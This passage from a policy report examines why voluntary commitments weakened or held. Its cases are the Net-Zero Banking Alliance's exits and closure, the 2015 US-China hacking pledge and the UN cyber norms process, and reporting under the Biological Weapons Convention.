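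But the legal worries dated back years. Sastry and colleagues cite reports that US banks threatened to leave in September 2022 over strict UN criteria for phasing out coal, oil and gas. The banks stayed for two more years, so either the political risk grew or the benefits of membership shrank.

Researchers who interviewed more than 80 executives argue in Currency's *Banks retreat from climate change commitments* that banks retreated more for commercial reasons than political ones. High energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine made oil and gas more profitable, and European banks that sharply cut fossil fuel lending lost the business to other lenders. Bank loans to oil and gas companies reached a three-year high of $869 billion in 2024.

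The deadlines also fit this account. JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs all joined in October 2021, so their 36-month deadline fell in October 2024, shortly before they left. By May 2024, Goldman Sachs had set targets in only three sectors. Truzaar Dordi, a climate finance researcher quoted in Mongabay's *Banking alliance aimed at limiting fossil fuel investments collapses* (2025), called Trump's election "absolutely a catalyst" for a process that was already under way. His explanation seems the best reading of the US exits, because the political threat and the harder obligations arrived at almost the same time.

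Banks also had less to gain by staying. UBS (2025) said it had joined when the industry was still developing methods for handling financed emissions. By 2025 those methods existed, and a bank could use them without being a member, as Axios' *Why the implosion of a climate pact matters* (2025) noted soon after the US banks left.

The first departures mattered because the banks that left were large. Four of the six US banks (JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley) made up less than 3 percent of the members but held about $8.7 trillion, or 12 percent of the alliance's assets. Their exit may have made membership less attractive to other banks. Hartanto et al. examined share prices at 102 listed banks and found no significant average effect on the banks that left, but the shares of remaining members fell on several exit dates. They infer that investors saw staying as more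 costly once the alliance began to lose credibility. *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance* (Yildirim and Vanwalleghem, 2026) found no significant effect from exits, so there is little evidence that the departures made membership less attractive.

It is harder to show that banks left because their rivals did. The exits came in national clusters, which could mean that banks copied their closest rivals, but banks in one country also share regulators, politicians and clients, and might have left together without copying each other. The spread to Canada, Japan and Britain is somewhat better evidence of imitation, although large banks there do business in the United States and faced some of the same pressure.

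### How a threshold cascade works

Even a small loss can empty a group if each member's decision to stay depends on how many others remain. In a hypothetical group of ten banks, bank 1 leaves for reasons of its own. Bank 2 stays only if at least nine others do, bank 3 only if at least eight do, and so on down to bank 10, which needs just one.

When bank 1 leaves, bank 2 has eight fellow members but needs nine to stay, so it leaves too. Bank 3 then has seven but needs eight, so it also leaves. The remaining banks leave in turn for the same reason, until bank 10 is alone and leaves as well. The other nine banks would have stayed if bank 1 had not left.

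Now suppose that bank 2 needs only eight other members to stay, instead of nine. When bank 1 leaves, bank 2 still has eight, so it stays, as does everyone else, and the group settles at nine. The first group collapses while the second loses only one bank, even though a survey of average commitment would show almost no difference between them. They differ only in bank 2's threshold, and only by one.

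The cascade can restart if the departing bank is large. If the others count losing bank 1 as losing two ordinary members, banks 2 and 3 each have the equivalent of seven fellow members, fewer than the eight they need, so both leave and the rest follow.

The real alliance followed this pattern only partway. If it lost 18 of its 145 members by July 2025, well over 100 probably remained when it closed. UNEP FI (2025) announced a vote on replacing the membership organization with public guidance, and the remaining banks approved the change instead of leaving one by one. Such a vote lets members abandon a pledge together, so no bank has to explain its own exit.

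### The insurers' earlier collapse

The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, which UNEP FI also hosted, had already collapsed under a different US president. Seven large European insurers and reinsurers founded it in 2021: AXA, Allianz, Aviva, Munich Re, SCOR, Swiss Re and Zurich. Munich Re left in March 2023, citing antitrust risk, and Zurich followed within days. In May, 23 US state attorneys general wrote to members questioning whether the alliance was legal. By the end of that month, Aviva was the only founder left. The alliance relaxed its target-setting rules that summer, as the banks later did, and UNEP replaced it with a discussion forum in April 2024.

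Such a collapse therefore did not require Trump's return to office. State officials could create enough legal risk to worry companies based in Europe. The insurers' alliance was also smaller, with about 30 members at its peak, so losing six founders removed much of its weight at once. An alliance of asset managers suspended its activities in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, its largest member, left (ESG Dive, 2025). All three groups lost very large members before they stopped work, but they also faced similar accusations, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the departures from that of the legal threat.

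### Whether members lent differently

Sastry and colleagues tested how the pledge affected lending. They used data for 2018 to 2023 from the European Central Bank's register of loans to companies, which covers nearly all lending within the euro area. Of the 331 banking groups in the register, 34 had joined the alliance. These were mostly very large, with average assets of €446 billion compared with about €30 billion for the others, and they lent a larger share of their money to mining, which includes oil and gas.

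A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead because demand for loans also changes. Members had cut lending to the sectors they targeted by 20 percent since 2018, The Japan Times (2024) reported, but banks outside the alliance had cut theirs by the same amount. The study therefore tested whether members shifted lending away from targeted sectors, relative to their other lending, by more than non-members did. Its strictest test compared a member's and a non-member's loans to the same company.

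It found no shift in lending, and its estimates rule out a relative cut of more than about 2.7 percent in targeted sectors. Members were 3 percentage points more likely to begin lending to a new company in those sectors after joining. They did not charge targeted companies noticeably more, although the data could not rule out a rise of up to 0.55 percentage points in interest rates for mining companies. Financing for renewable power grew no faster after banks joined.

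The study also tested the argument, often made by banks, that they do more good by pressing polluting clients to change than by dropping them. Companies whose main lender had joined the alliance were no more likely to set a climate target. Among 844 companies with emissions verified under the EU's carbon market, those borrowing from members did not make significantly larger cuts.

These results cover only European banks and roughly the first two years of a pledge with targets for 2030, so larger effects might have come later. But the near-perfect record of setting targets looks like the shallow compliance that Downs and colleagues warn about. Membership did bring banks a reward, as their environmental ratings rose by an average of 0.77 points on a ten-point scale after they joined.

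The lending results also complicate the commercial explanation for the exits. If members had not given up business, past losses don't explain why they left, though they may have expected to lose business as the later deadlines arrived. Yildirim and Vanwalleghem found that founding members' shares fell by an average of 2 percent when they joined, which suggests that investors expected membership to be costly.

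### What the closure removed

The closure's effect on lending probably did little harm to the climate. The guidance remains public, and many banks that left said they would keep their own targets. Wells Fargo dropped its targets in early 2025, but the other five large US banks still had theirs at that point. Banks in Southeast Asia also said they remained committed, according to Eco-Business' *As NZBA shuts down membership model, Southeast Asian banks reaffirm decarbonisation efforts*.

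Those assurances have not held up well. TPI Centre's *State of the Banking Transition 2026* (2026), which assesses 36 large banks, found that they had reduced their overall ambition over three years and that some had cancelled commitments. None set a new 2030 target in 2026. But target-setting had peaked in 2022 and 2023, so the decline began while the alliance was still growing. The closure also led the campaign group BankTrack to stop monitoring whether members kept their alliance commitments.

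The secretariat could do little to prevent any of this. It could help banks set targets, but the members controlled the rules and could vote to weaken them or to close the alliance. Its main sanction was to remove a bank that failed to report, which would not deter a bank that wanted to leave. Better verification would not have helped much, since the departures were public.

Another weakness in reporting was that it tracked whether banks had published targets and plans, but the secretariat could not add up the scattered figures on financed emissions to show whether members were making progress as a group. A bank could therefore be in good standing while lending as it would have done anyway. Two months before Goldman Sachs left, the October 2024 progress report recorded that membership was rising and target-setting was almost complete.

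## Cyber norms: the 2015 US-China pledge and the United Nations process

Governments that break promises about hacking do so in secret and usually deny it, unlike the banks, which left their alliance in public. In July 2015, experts working under the United Nations agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. That September, the United States and China pledged not to steal trade secrets by hacking.

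Intrusions by China-based hackers fell steeply around the time of the pledge, but by 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking it, and the talks attached to it had stopped. The UN process survived a breakdown and a split and became permanent, although states kept attacking the kind of infrastructure the norms are supposed to protect.

### What the two presidents promised

A US commission estimated in 2013 that theft of intellectual property, by hacking and other means, cost the American economy $300 billion a year. It attributed 50 to 80 percent of the theft to China, according to The Strategist's *Hacking for ca$h* (2018). In the summer of 2015, shortly before President Xi Jinping was due in Washington, the press reported that President Obama was ready to impose sanctions. Beijing responded by sending one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials to negotiate, according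 to Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat*.

According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), the two sides agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets or other intellectual property with the aim of giving "competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) has the same words, so the governments at least agreed on what they had promised.

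Obama called the result a "common understanding" and said in the same remarks, transcribed by The American Presidency Project, that the US government did not spy for commercial gain. If so, the pledge required only China to change its behavior. In return, China mainly got relief from the threat of sanctions.

The clause about intent left a large gap. Both sides still accepted spying for national security, and many stolen files could serve a weapons programme as well as a company. To prove a breach, an accuser would have to show who took the data and why. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) cites navigation technology as an example of a target with military, security and economic value, and notes that investigators can rarely classify such a theft without seeing how the thief uses the data. CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) calls the result a grey zone.

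The two governments also set up a hotline and a ministerial dialogue that was to meet twice a year. The dialogue's task was to review how promptly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, but it did not include checking whether the theft had stopped. Neither side had to report on its own conduct, and the dialogue had no secretariat.

The dialogue began on schedule. Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* records meetings in December 2015 and June 2016, and in August 2016 China's Ministry of Public Security reported that the hotline was running. A third meeting followed in December 2016. The Trump administration then replaced the dialogue with a broader one on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met once, in October 2017.

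### Counting the intrusions

Neither government verified the pledge, so the best evidence comes from FireEye, a US security firm that investigated breaches and monitored its customers' networks. It identified 262 intrusions since early 2013 by 72 groups that it believed were based in China or working for Chinese state interests. Of these intrusions, 182 were in the United States and the rest were in 25 other countries.

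The company published its monthly totals only as a chart, but FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives the totals for April 2014 and May 2016. The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West* gives approximate counts for dates in between.

| Date | Active intrusions | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | 60 | Segal and Laskai |
| April 2014 | More than 70 | FCW |
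| Early 2015 | Just over 30 | The Cipher Brief |
| Around the pledge, September 2015 | About two dozen | The Cipher Brief |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 5 | FCW |

On these round numbers, the count fell by about 65 between April 2014 and May 2016, and about 70 percent of that drop came before the pledge. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) puts the steepest decline in the summer before the pledge. The proportional decline was larger afterwards, however, at about four-fifths of the remaining count, compared with about two-thirds before the pledge. The pledge cannot have started the decline, but it may have helped prolong it.

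The chart must count an intrusion in every month that it remained active, not just the month it began. If each of the 262 intrusions appeared in only one month, they would average fewer than seven a month over the 40 months, far below the totals of 60 or 70. The monthly total therefore falls when hackers break into fewer networks, but also when companies throw them out sooner. Some of the decline might reflect better defences, particularly after several well-publicized breaches in 2013 had put American companies on their guard.

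FireEye could also see only what its customers and investigations revealed. If hackers had become better at avoiding detection, the count would have fallen even if they stole just as much. The count also includes intrusions into government as well as company networks, so it does not directly measure the conduct the pledge ruled out.

The hacking of companies continued. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 China-based groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. The victims included semiconductor manufacturers, a healthcare organization and a media company. In several cases FireEye saw no data leave the network, so even a detailed record of an intrusion did not settle whether anyone had broken the pledge.

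### Why the intrusions fell

MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that some in the US administration saw the decline as proof that a mixture of indictments, sanctions and diplomacy was working. The timing fits this explanation well. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with stealing trade secrets, the first such case against a foreign government's personnel, and FireEye's count began to fall around the middle of that year. An order allowing sanctions followed in April 2015. On this view, the pledge, like the Japanese steel producers' "voluntary" quotas, got most of its force from the threat behind it.

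Reform of China's military may also explain the decline. Since 2012 Xi had been cracking down on parts of the government and military that used state resources for their own ends, which could have included military hackers selling stolen data on the side. In December 2015 the People's Liberation Army put most of its cyber units into a new Strategic Support Force. The Strategist judges that the army's signals intelligence department, which had once spied on behalf of state-owned companies, probably moved away from commercial hacking as the military prepared for cyber warfare. The decline was already 18 months old when the new force was created, so the force could not have started it. But the crackdown began early enough to have done so, and the army may have begun to change before it announced the reorganization.

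The theft may also have moved to people who were harder to catch. According to CFR, unnamed officials told the Washington Post that the 2014 indictments had pushed much of the activity from the army to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. In February 2016, The Christian Science Monitor reported, the security firm CrowdStrike found the same "mission shift" and no sign that economic espionage was ending. Dave Aitel, a former National Security Agency official whom Segal quotes, thought skilled hackers needed fewer intrusions.

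Some of the hackers changed targets as well. The Russian security company Kaspersky reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. Segal and Laskai note an increase in Southeast Asia too. One would expect that pattern if Beijing wanted to calm relations with Washington, but not if there had been a general loss of interest in hacking.

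Soon after the summit, a writer at War on the Rocks proposed a test of whether Xi meant to keep his word. If he did, Chinese espionage should drop dramatically within weeks, because the army would be the first agency to draw down. Setting a test in advance was a good idea, but the result is ambiguous. Security companies reported new attacks on pharmaceutical firms three weeks after the deal, and The Cipher Brief found that activity levelled off soon after it. However, activity had already dropped before the visit, and FireEye suggests that Beijing may have wanted to avoid bad publicity during it. That earlier drop would have left less espionage to cut after the deal.

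The pledge probably deserves a minor share of the credit for the decline. American pressure and changes inside China explain why the decline began when it did, and the pledge gave both governments a reason not to reverse it while relations were good. The Cipher Brief similarly concludes that the deal locked in a trend already under way.

### The return of commercial hacking

In late 2017 or 2018, security companies began reporting new Chinese intrusions into American companies. In November 2017 the Justice Department charged three employees of a Chinese security company with hacking three firms for commercial advantage. A year later Rob Joyce, a senior National Security Agency official, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the 2015 agreement.

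China had made similar promises to other governments by then, including Britain, Canada, Germany and Australia, and all the G20 countries had endorsed the norm in November 2015. This wider support did not ensure compliance. According to Segal, a September 2018 review by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute found China clearly or probably in breach of its promises to the United States, Germany and Australia.

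CNAS argued in April 2018 that there was limited evidence of blatant violations of the pledge, largely because its terms were so ambiguous. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018) described persistent Chinese activity, but at volumes well below those before the 2015 pledge. The center is part of the US government, which was then accusing China of a breach.

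Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the return. Beijing may never have intended to stop. It may have already planned to move the work to quieter hackers, and used the pledge to win diplomatic credit for the move. The dip would then be the time it took to set up new operations. Alternatively, China may have kept the bargain until it had little to gain from restraint, once the Trump administration was imposing tariffs and blocking Chinese investment.

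CrowdStrike's findings favour the first explanation, because they date from early 2016, long before the trade war. But the second explains why the restraint seemed to apply mainly to American targets, and both could be true. If the second is even partly right, Washington undermined its own leverage, because the threat of punishment deters a government only if it expects to avoid punishment by behaving well.

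Neither government formally renounced the pledge. It decayed first because China broke it, according to the United States, and then because the two governments stopped holding their dialogue. A better inspection system might have exposed the theft sooner, but neither side would have let the other inspect its intelligence services.

### Eleven norms and six forums

The UN norms cover more kinds of state conduct than the US-China pledge did, and they apply to every country. Experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on them in July 2015. Under the norms, states should not damage other countries' critical infrastructure, attack the emergency teams that respond to cyber incidents, or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. They should also help countries whose infrastructure is under attack, report software vulnerabilities responsibly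 and respect human rights online. The White House and the Chinese government welcomed the experts' report at the September summit, and in December the General Assembly called on all UN members to be guided by it.

The norm on critical infrastructure covers only intentional damage that is contrary to a state's obligations under international law, so its reach depends on what international law already forbids in cyberspace. Disagreement over that question was the main reason a new group of 25 experts failed to agree on a report in June 2017. They could not settle how to describe the right of self-defence, countermeasures and the laws of war in relation to cyber operations. The United States wanted explicit language, but Cuba objected that it would legitimize military action in response to hacking, and Russia and China also resisted it.

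The process split in 2018. The General Assembly voted 119 to 46 for Russia's proposal, a working group open to all UN members, and 138 to 12 for the United States' proposal, another small group of experts. The UN has 193 members, so at least 64 must have voted for both. Many governments evidently cared more about having talks than about which great power ran them.

| Forum | Years | Participants | Result |
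|---|---|---|---|
| Group of experts | 2014–2015 | 20 countries | The 11 norms |
| Group of experts | 2016–2017 | 25 countries | No agreed report |
| Open working group | 2019–2021 | All UN members | Agreed report, March 2021 |
| Group of experts | 2019–2021 | 25 countries | Agreed report, May 2021 |
| Second open working group | 2021–2025 | All UN members | Annual reports and a final report, July 2025 |
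| Global Mechanism | From 2026 | All UN members | Permanent |

The two rival forums ended up supporting each other. Both reached consensus in 2021 and reaffirmed the 11 norms. The working group moved its unresolved disputes into a separate summary by its chair, while the expert group explained in more detail what each norm requires and agreed on a cautious reference to the laws of war. A second working group took over that year. Although Russia invaded Ukraine two months after the new group's first session, the group agreed on reports in 2022, 2023 and 2024 and a final one in July 2025.

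That final report settled the design of the Global Mechanism, which held its first meetings in 2026. The mechanism has a plenary session every year, a review conference every five years, and two groups for more detailed work, one of them on helping countries build up their cyber defences. The UN's disarmament office serves as its secretariat. Because the mechanism is permanent, the process can no longer lapse when a mandate runs out. Every earlier forum had an end date, and each time states had to fight over what came next.

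### What the consensus rule protects

These forums adopt a text only if no participating state objects. This rule is often criticized because a single government can block progress, as happened in 2017, but it also makes the existing norms very hard to weaken. Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance could weaken their pledge with two-thirds of the votes cast, whereas weakening the 2015 norms would require the consent of every country that supports them. The wording of the norms has not changed in more than a decade.

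The need for consensus makes it hard for UN reports to name states that break the norms. A government accused of an attack can block any report that blames it, so the agreed reports describe threats to hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure without saying which states are responsible. The UN process could also go dormant, as the Conference on Disarmament has, since both are permanent and work by consensus.

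One of the practical tools the process has produced is a directory of contacts, which the UN opened in May 2024. Each government can list the diplomats and technical staff whom others should call during a serious incident. By early 2025 more than 110 countries had joined, or nearly three in five UN members. The UN sends test messages every six months to see whether the contacts reply. These tests provide a small amount of verification, but they show only that someone will answer, and a government can keep its entry up to date while its intelligence services break into a neighbour's power grid.

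Reporting on the norms themselves is weaker. Since 2021, UN forums have encouraged states to fill in a voluntary survey, hosted by the UN's disarmament research institute, on how they are putting the norms into practice. Unlike the declarations that states owe under the biological weapons treaty, the survey has no annual deadline. Governments can keep their answers private, and few have published them. Without a due date, lapses in reporting are almost impossible to measure.

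Participation churn is close to zero in the open forums because every UN member belongs automatically. The United States voted against creating either working group, then took part in both. Low churn here is therefore weak evidence of how much any government values the norms.

### A norm that survives its breaches

On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly endorsed the experts' report, a cyberattack cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over it. Segal and Laskai note that in February 2018 seven governments blamed Russia for the previous year's NotPetya attack, in which malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. In 2022 Western governments blamed Russia for disrupting a satellite network as its invasion of Ukraine began. In 2024 the United States and its allies warned that Chinese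 state-backed hackers had gained footholds in American energy, water and transport networks, apparently to prepare for a future conflict.

Russia and China deny such accusations, and the conduct is not confined to them. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had placed code inside Russia's power grid. Gaining access in preparation for a conflict may not breach the infrastructure norm, because the norm concerns damage, and lawyers can argue over whether an attack during a war violates it. Even so, the norms were meant to reduce these dangers, and several of the governments involved had helped to write them.

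One defence of the norms comes from international law. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, ruling on US support for rebels in Nicaragua, reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it breaks the rule but defends itself by appealing to the rule's own exceptions. By that reasoning, a norm is at risk when violators stop trying to justify their actions. Cyberattackers mostly deny responsibility rather than justify their actions, which at least concedes that the act would be wrong. But denial is easy when the evidence is secret, so it is weak support for the norm.

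The responses of victims and their allies provide better support. After a destructive attack on Albania's government systems in 2022, Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran, and the White House cited the norm against damaging critical infrastructure when it condemned Iran. The norm gave the two governments a standard that Iran had not objected to at the time. It did not stop the attack, and Albania made its own decision to expel Iran's diplomats.

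States might have attacked more infrastructure without the norms. Governments may have rejected some operations for fear of condemnation, but those decisions would be secret. For the US-China pledge, FireEye's count at least gave outsiders a trend to debate. The UN process keeps no count of attacks by states, and its consensus rule would let the states named in such a count veto it.

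## Annual declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), unlike the UN cyber norms, has a fixed date each year by which members are to report on their own conduct. The convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It legally forbids its 189 members to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. But it has no inspectors, and the annual reports are politically but not legally binding. The Soviet Union filed them from the first year of reporting while secretly running a vast biological weapons programme.

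### A binding ban with political reporting

A government that suspects another of cheating can raise the matter with it or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. The Council's five permanent members all belong to the convention, and each can veto an investigation. No government requested an investigation until 2022, when Russia asked for one into American-supported laboratories in Ukraine and the Council voted it down.

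Members agreed in 1986 to exchange annual reports, known as confidence-building measures, to reduce suspicion about each other's research, and they first did so in 1987. *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022), by the treaty's small secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit, describes the system. Governments now fill in six forms, which cover high-security laboratories and biological defence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, policies on publishing research, relevant laws, past offensive and defensive programmes, and vaccine factories. The forms don't cover companies that make DNA to order, whose screening of customers is voluntary. A government with nothing new to declare can say so on a cover sheet, so a valid report may take very little work.

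The reports are due on 15 April and cover the previous calendar year. Members can read all of them, but the public can read only those that governments agree to publish. Daniel Feakes, the support unit's chief, told a meeting transcribed by the United Nations (2025) that about 65 percent of the reports were restricted to members in 2025.

Governments disagree about whether they have to take part. The 1986 agreement said members "are to implement" the measures, while later conferences urged or called on them to do so. In August 2025 delegates were still arguing over whether reporting was completely voluntary or a political obligation, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025), one of the analyst Richard Guthrie's daily accounts. Several wanted to settle the question by making the reports mandatory.

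In practice, a state that submits no declaration faces no penalty. The BWC Implementation Support Unit reminds every government three months before the deadline and offers help. In its guidance, *How to submit*, the unit advises governments that a late declaration is much better than none.

### Who reports and who stays silent

For most of the system's history, fewer than half of the members took part. The counts below come from the support unit and from CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). The membership figures for 1987 and 2003 are approximate.

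| Year | Reports | Members | Share of members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 17 | About 110 | About 15 percent |
| 2003 | 35 | About 150 | About 23 percent |
| 2006 | 58 | 155 | 37 percent |
| 2011 | 69 | 165 | 42 percent |
| 2016 | 83 | 177 | 47 percent |
| 2021 | 92 | 183 | 50 percent |
| 2023 | 106 | 185 | 57 percent |
| 2024 | 113 | 187 | 60 percent |
| 2025, to 12 September | 108 | 189 | 57 percent |

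The 2025 count will probably exceed the 2024 record, because by mid-August the unit had received 14 more reports than at the same point a year earlier. Participation has also fallen at times, as it did from 52 reports in 1996 to 35 in 2003. Most of that decline came while governments were still negotiating a stronger system.

By August 2025, 63 members had reported in each of the previous six years and 35 had never reported. The other 91, almost half the membership, had reported at least once but not every year. Some regular reporters had not yet filed for 2025, so the true number of steady reporters is probably a little higher than 63.

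Nine countries reported every year from 1987 to 2021: Canada, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. China has missed only the first two years. India, Brazil, South Africa and every current EU member except Croatia, which missed one year, also reported every year from 2017 to 2021.

The states that reported only occasionally are more varied. Fiji reported four years in a row in the 1990s and then stopped. North Korea reported once, in 1990, and Iran reported 11 times in 35 years. The states that had never reported by 2021 were mostly small or poor countries in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific, such as Burundi, Dominica and Nauru, but they also included Vietnam, Venezuela and Uruguay.

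Much of this failure to report seems to come from a lack of capacity, as the managerial theory would predict. The officials who prepare the reports told the support unit that they were short of staff and often had no legal authority to demand information from other ministries. In a 2024 survey of about 60 of them, 42 percent had done the job for only one or two years, and a third spent more than two weeks on each report. Bhutan, which has reported every year since 2015, told the August 2025 meeting that the main obstacle was a lack of resources rather than of political will. But a lack of resources can hardly explain why Denmark sent no reports from 1998 to 2004.

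No country has ever withdrawn from the convention, so counting departures would put participation churn close to zero, but reporting looks less stable. Between 2020 and 2021, 11 members started or resumed reporting and four stopped. Those 15 changes among 183 members amount to churn of about 8 percent. Because most of the changes were additions, the churn was a sign of recovery.

### What the support unit and electronic forms changed

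Before 2006, the UN's disarmament office compiled the reports into a single document, typically more than 1,000 pages long and in a mixture of six languages, and delivered printed copies to diplomatic missions. The office had no explicit authority to send reminders, chase missing reports or help governments write them.

Members created the Implementation Support Unit that year to do this work. It began with three staff, and a 2022 conference decided to add a fourth, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). Members pay the unit's whole cost. By comparison, the organization that verifies the ban on chemical weapons has around 500 staff.

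The unit's early effect looks modest. The number of reports rose from 58 in 2006 to 66 the next year, but reached only 73 by 2015. The number had risen faster in the three years before the unit opened. Participation grew faster after 2020, when the unit expanded its training. The unit has run 55 training events for officials from 145 member countries since 2022. The number of members that had never reported fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025, and the number reporting on time rose from 39 to 67.

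Electronic submission probably mattered less than the training. The unit introduced an online platform in 2018 and rebuilt it in 2024, but only 30 of the first 102 reports in 2025 came through it, and most governments still emailed theirs. The platform did make other countries' reports easier to search and translate. The Covid-19 pandemic may also have encouraged governments to report, since it drew their attention to biological risks just as participation began to climb.

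More reports do not necessarily mean more scrutiny. The support unit has no mandate to analyse what governments send. In the unit's 2024 survey, 59 percent of officials said they never or hardly ever looked at other countries' reports, and only 7 percent did so regularly. Shearer and colleagues conclude in *BWC confidence building measures* (2024) that the system has not meaningfully increased confidence in compliance, partly because of doubts about whether the reports are complete and accurate. AI developers' voluntary reports to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, could also go largely unread.

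A small staff can evidently help willing governments to report. It can't do much about a government that reports every year and lies.

### The Soviet programme behind the declarations

The Soviet Union helped write the ban and was one of three governments that held the treaty's official records. It nevertheless expanded its weapons work in the early 1970s under Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a maker of civilian drugs and vaccines. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

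In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western suspicion about the outbreak was part of the background to the 1986 agreement on annual reports, which cover unusual outbreaks among other things. Moscow submitted its first report in 1987 and sent one every year afterwards, without admitting that it had a weapons programme.

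Western governments learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, a former director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in 1989. The British and American governments then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. They found equipment that was hard to explain as civilian research, but their hosts denied everything.

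President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and he ordered an end to the weapons programme. In its report that year, Russia used a form on past activities that members had added in 1991 to admit to an offensive programme that had lasted until March 1992. The form gave Russia a place to disclose the programme, but a defection, foreign pressure and a change of government led it to do so.

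The confession was also incomplete. The US State Department has complained for years that Russia's reports do not satisfactorily document whether it destroyed its old weapons, and since 2021 it has assessed that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies. Russia has one of the best reporting records of any member, so judging compliance by submissions alone would put it near the top.

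The convention had been in force for 14 years when Pasechnik defected. In the first example of the simple model of cheating and detection, if each period lasts a year, cheating becomes worthwhile once detection takes more than six years. The Soviet reports did not speed up detection, because they gave outsiders no way to compare the declared activities with the real ones.

A country can also leave out work it considers legal. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that American government agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb, assembled a small germ factory from commercially available equipment and planned to make a more dangerous strain of anthrax. Officials described all three projects as defensive, but the United States had not declared them in its annual reports. Even a government with no offensive programme may therefore conceal research if it fears disclosure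 would help an enemy.

### The verification protocol that failed in 2001

Governments began negotiating a legally binding protocol in 1995 to give the convention a verification system. By the spring of 2001 the chair of the talks, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete draft of about 200 pages. The protocol would have required members to declare certain laboratories and factories, and allowed inspectors to visit a random selection of them. Members could also have requested an investigation of a suspected breach, and a permanent organization would have run the system.

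On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not accept the draft and that further changes would not fix it. The talks, which operated by consensus, stopped within weeks. CBW Events (2025) notes that without the consensus rule the work could have continued, as a number of delegates wanted. That December the United States proposed formally ending the negotiators' mandate, and the treaty's five-yearly review conference adjourned for almost a year. It never adopted a final declaration and made no decisions about the annual reports.

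European governments and many arms control researchers thought the protocol would have helped. It would have made declarations mandatory, so that failing to submit one would be a breach, which it still is not. A government running a weapons plant under civilian cover would have had to either omit the plant from its declaration and risk exposure by a defector or satellite, or declare it and prepare for visits. Supporters thought this would make a programme harder and more expensive to hide, though they did not expect inspectors to catch every violation. They were comparing the protocol with having no verification at all.

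The Bush administration replied that inspectors could not tell a weapons programme from legitimate work, because both use the same microbes and fermenters. A small team could clean up its laboratory before a visit, or work at a site it had never declared, so a clean inspection might give false reassurance. American officials also feared that visits would expose secrets about biological defence, and drug companies worried about losing trade secrets. Some critics wanted tougher inspections. Amy Smithson of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, consulted industry specialists and argued that the draft's visits were too weak to detect much.

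The 1991 visits to Biopreparat offer some support to both sides. Experts recognized suspicious equipment at large sites that their hosts presented as civilian, which suggests that visits can reveal signs of a violation. But the experts could not prove what the equipment was for, and the Soviet government continued to deny that it had a weapons programme. The chemical weapons ban, which does have inspectors, has a similar record in Syria. Inspectors repeatedly found gaps in the declarations Syria made after it joined in 2013, but the government still used sarin in 2017.

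The protocol would probably have made a programme as large as the Soviet one much harder to hide, but done little against a small one. That is a benefit, because a large state programme could do the most damage. But the American objection has become stronger since 2001, because advances in biotechnology have reduced the space and staff needed for dangerous work.

### The working group up to late 2026

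Verification returned to the formal agenda in December 2022, when a review conference set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The group covers seven topics, including the annual reports and "compliance and verification", and must agree on its recommendations by consensus. Its mandate allows 60 days of substantive meetings over four years.

Disputes over procedure have taken up some of the convention's limited meeting time. The annual meeting of members in December 2025 was planned for three days but ended on the first. The *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (BWC Meeting of States Parties, 2025) records that the 119 delegations could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure. About a dozen delegations spoke when the meeting resumed, and none explicitly supported Russia's position in the dispute, according to CBW Events (2025).

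The working group made more progress in August 2026. Delegates provisionally agreed on the section about annual reports, after Iran and the United States had both asked for more time to consider it. They also approved most of the text on verification. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by the end of the session they had accepted 93.5 percent of the draft in formal or informal talks. But if they don't agree on the final report as a whole, no government has to stand by the parts it accepted.

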